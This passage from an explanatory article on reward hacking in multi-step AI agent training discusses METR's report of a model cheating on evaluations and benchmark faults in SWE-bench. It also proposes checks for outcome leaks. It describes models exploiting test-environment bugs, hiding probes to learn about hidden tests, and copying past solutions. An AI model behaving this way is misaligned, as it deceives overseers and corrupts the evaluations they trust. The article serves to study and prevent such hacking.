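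This assumes that the agent can't manipulate the score. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in June that this was a poor assumption for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluation measured the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in time taken by a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task disallows, as cheating.

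| How METR treated detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of the three measurements as robust. The raw score was more than 20 times the corrected score, and the correction depended on catching the cheating.

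One of METR's examples closely resembles a multi-step hack. The model put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden test suite. In the running example, the agent could hide such a probe among its tests at the first step and use what it learned to write the code at the second. Suppose this raised the held-out score to 1.0, and the overseer found the tests slightly odd and gave them 0.5. If the held-out score were added to the overseer's approval, the first step would get 1.5, more than the 1.4 for honest, thorough tests. Without the held-out score, the probe would get 0.5 and the honest tests 0.6. METR's example shows that current models can get information about hidden tests, although METR was evaluating a finished model rather than training one, and it notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

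Held-out tests can also be wrong without any interference. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a widely used set of 500 programming problems with hidden tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems. In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular implementation details and so rejected correct programs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description didn't mention. These figures don't apply to the full set, since OpenAI picked problems that its model often failed.

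The audit also found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions, which they must have seen in training. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the problem description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. A high score on such a problem partly reflects memory, so it is weak evidence that the agent's earlier steps were good.

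OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but retracted the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human judgement flagged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks, and human engineers flagged 34.1%. Some tests had low coverage, so incomplete solutions could pass, the same fault as the trivial tests in the running example. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the automated review did in 4.1%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

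Faults that the agent can't influence, such as faulty tests, mostly weaken the signal from an approval score. If 30% of the held-out tasks gave both kinds of code the same score, the gap between thorough and trivial tests would shrink from 0.4 to 0.28, but thorough tests would still score higher. Cheating can reverse that order, as the probe does, so developers considering a new measure should worry first about whether the agent can influence it.

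Held-out scores are still useful for evaluation. If nobody trains on them, training doesn't reward the agent for inflating them. A developer who uses them to choose between training runs applies some selection pressure, as with audits, but far less than if the scores entered every update.

### Three checks for leaks

Developers can test for leaks without knowing which hack to look for. The easiest test is to change a later reward in the recorded data, keep everything else the same, and check whether the training signal for an earlier step changes.

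For example, suppose the agent wrote thorough tests half the time in a batch and trivial tests the other half, and the second-step reward is increased by 1 whenever the tests were trivial. The table shows how much higher the first-step signal is for thorough tests than for trivial ones. The two schemes that count later rewards use γ = 1.

| Training signal for the first step | Original data | Changed reward, old critic | Changed reward, refitted critic |
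|---|---|---|---|
| Own approval minus a baseline | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One reward plus the next state's value | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Full return | −0.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The developer has to refit the critic before checking for leaks, because a leak through a value estimate appears only after the critic has been trained on the changed reward (middle row). The same test detects truncation errors that carry a value estimate across the cut between steps.

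The developer should compare the signals for two actions from the same state, rather than look at one signal alone. In this example, a baseline fitted to full returns would rise from 1.4 to 1.9 and lower both signals by 0.5, which looks like a leak but does not change which action training favours. Code that rescales rewards, as Heath's does, may also multiply every signal by a common factor.

The developer must also refit the approval model on the changed records and use it to score the same tests again. If the score for trivial tests rises, outcome information is leaking into approval through the model's training data. A model fitted only to trusted people's past work should give the same scores as before, apart from any randomness in the fitting.

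Changing a reward in the data can't reveal whether a human overseer has seen a result. For that, the developer can have some overseers score steps with the result and others score the same steps without it. It would be a mistake to look only at whether scores correlate with outcomes, because good foresight also produces a correlation. The difference between the two groups is more informative:

$$\text{score with result} - \text{score without} = a + b \times \text{outcome}$$

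The constant a raises all scores equally, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. The slope b measures the leak, and in the running example it changes the agent's choice once it exceeds one third. Suppose informed overseers give thorough tests 0.74 and trivial tests 0.70, while uninformed overseers give them 0.6 and 0.5. With pass rates of 0.7 for thorough tests and 1.0 for trivial ones, b is 0.2. Thorough tests still score higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.04. The same slope would reverse the choice if the uninformed scores were close enough.

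If a language model scores each step twice for this comparison and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, about 70 steps are enough to detect an average shift of 0.1 with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level. People would remember their first score, so the two sets of human scores have to come from separate groups. If the scores within each group also have a standard deviation of 0.3, each group would need to give about 140 ratings.

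The third check is to change something the agent might secretly be using, as Farquhar and colleagues did when they swapped nationalities in the loan applications. In the coding task, the developer could replace the agent's tests with tests written by a person before the agent writes its code. If the held-out score rises from 0.4 to nearly 0.8, the agent's own tests were limiting its solution.

This check detects hacks, which can occur without a leak. An agent trained without a leak might still exploit an accidental clue at the second step, and a leaky scheme might not have produced a hack yet. The check also works only for variables that somebody thinks to change. But because it measures what the agent does, it can reveal a problem that the other two checks missed. A sensible order would be to change the later rewards before training starts, then compare overseers on a sample of early steps,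 and then intervene on suspected variables at intervals during training.

### What withholding outcomes costs

Withholding outcomes from the overseer prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37, which surprised human experts. In Go, the final result is a perfect measure of success, so withholding it would reduce performance without improving safety.

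Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that Move 37 was the best example. Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's opponent, didn't dismiss the move when he returned to the board, and commentators seemed to make some sense of it once they had seen it. A top player might therefore have given it a fairly high score. Filan thought some of the opening moves AI systems have introduced fit the argument better, because people often saw their point only after playing through about ten more moves. Lindner suggested that a team of experts might come to approve of a move after debating it at length. If so, evaluating moves more carefully in advance could recover part of the loss without anyone looking at the result.

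How much it could recover is unknown. Filan proposed training a Go program with MONA, with approval coming from a strong amateur or a program at that level. The strength of the trained program would show how far an agent can surpass its overseer. Lindner liked the idea and expected that an agent could become significantly superhuman this way, because he often recognizes a student's research proposal as excellent even though he would not have thought of it. Such recognition is plausible for research plans, which come with an explanation, but less so for moves whose value becomes clear only through their consequences.

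Developers can reduce this drawback by making steps longer. Lindner described an agent that works for an hour before the overseer judges whether its approach is good, whereas ordinary training might let it work for a day and then score the result. Everything that happens within the hour, including test results, can count towards that step. He recommended the longest step in which the agent could neither cause catastrophic harm nor set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. But longer steps also allow more elaborate single-step hacks and give the overseer more to check.

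Giving the agent a little more foresight doesn't always help. In a small decision problem that Farquhar and colleagues constructed, an agent that considers only the next reward happens to choose the best path and gets a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead chooses the other path and gets −91. The example shows that performance needn't rise steadily with the optimization horizon. An overseer who sees only the next few results of a step could make the same mistake as the two-step agent.

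Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting depends on how good the outcome measure is and how much harm a hack could do. For a board game, developers should use the result. For current agents, Farquhar and colleagues advise trying better monitoring first, unless developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all.
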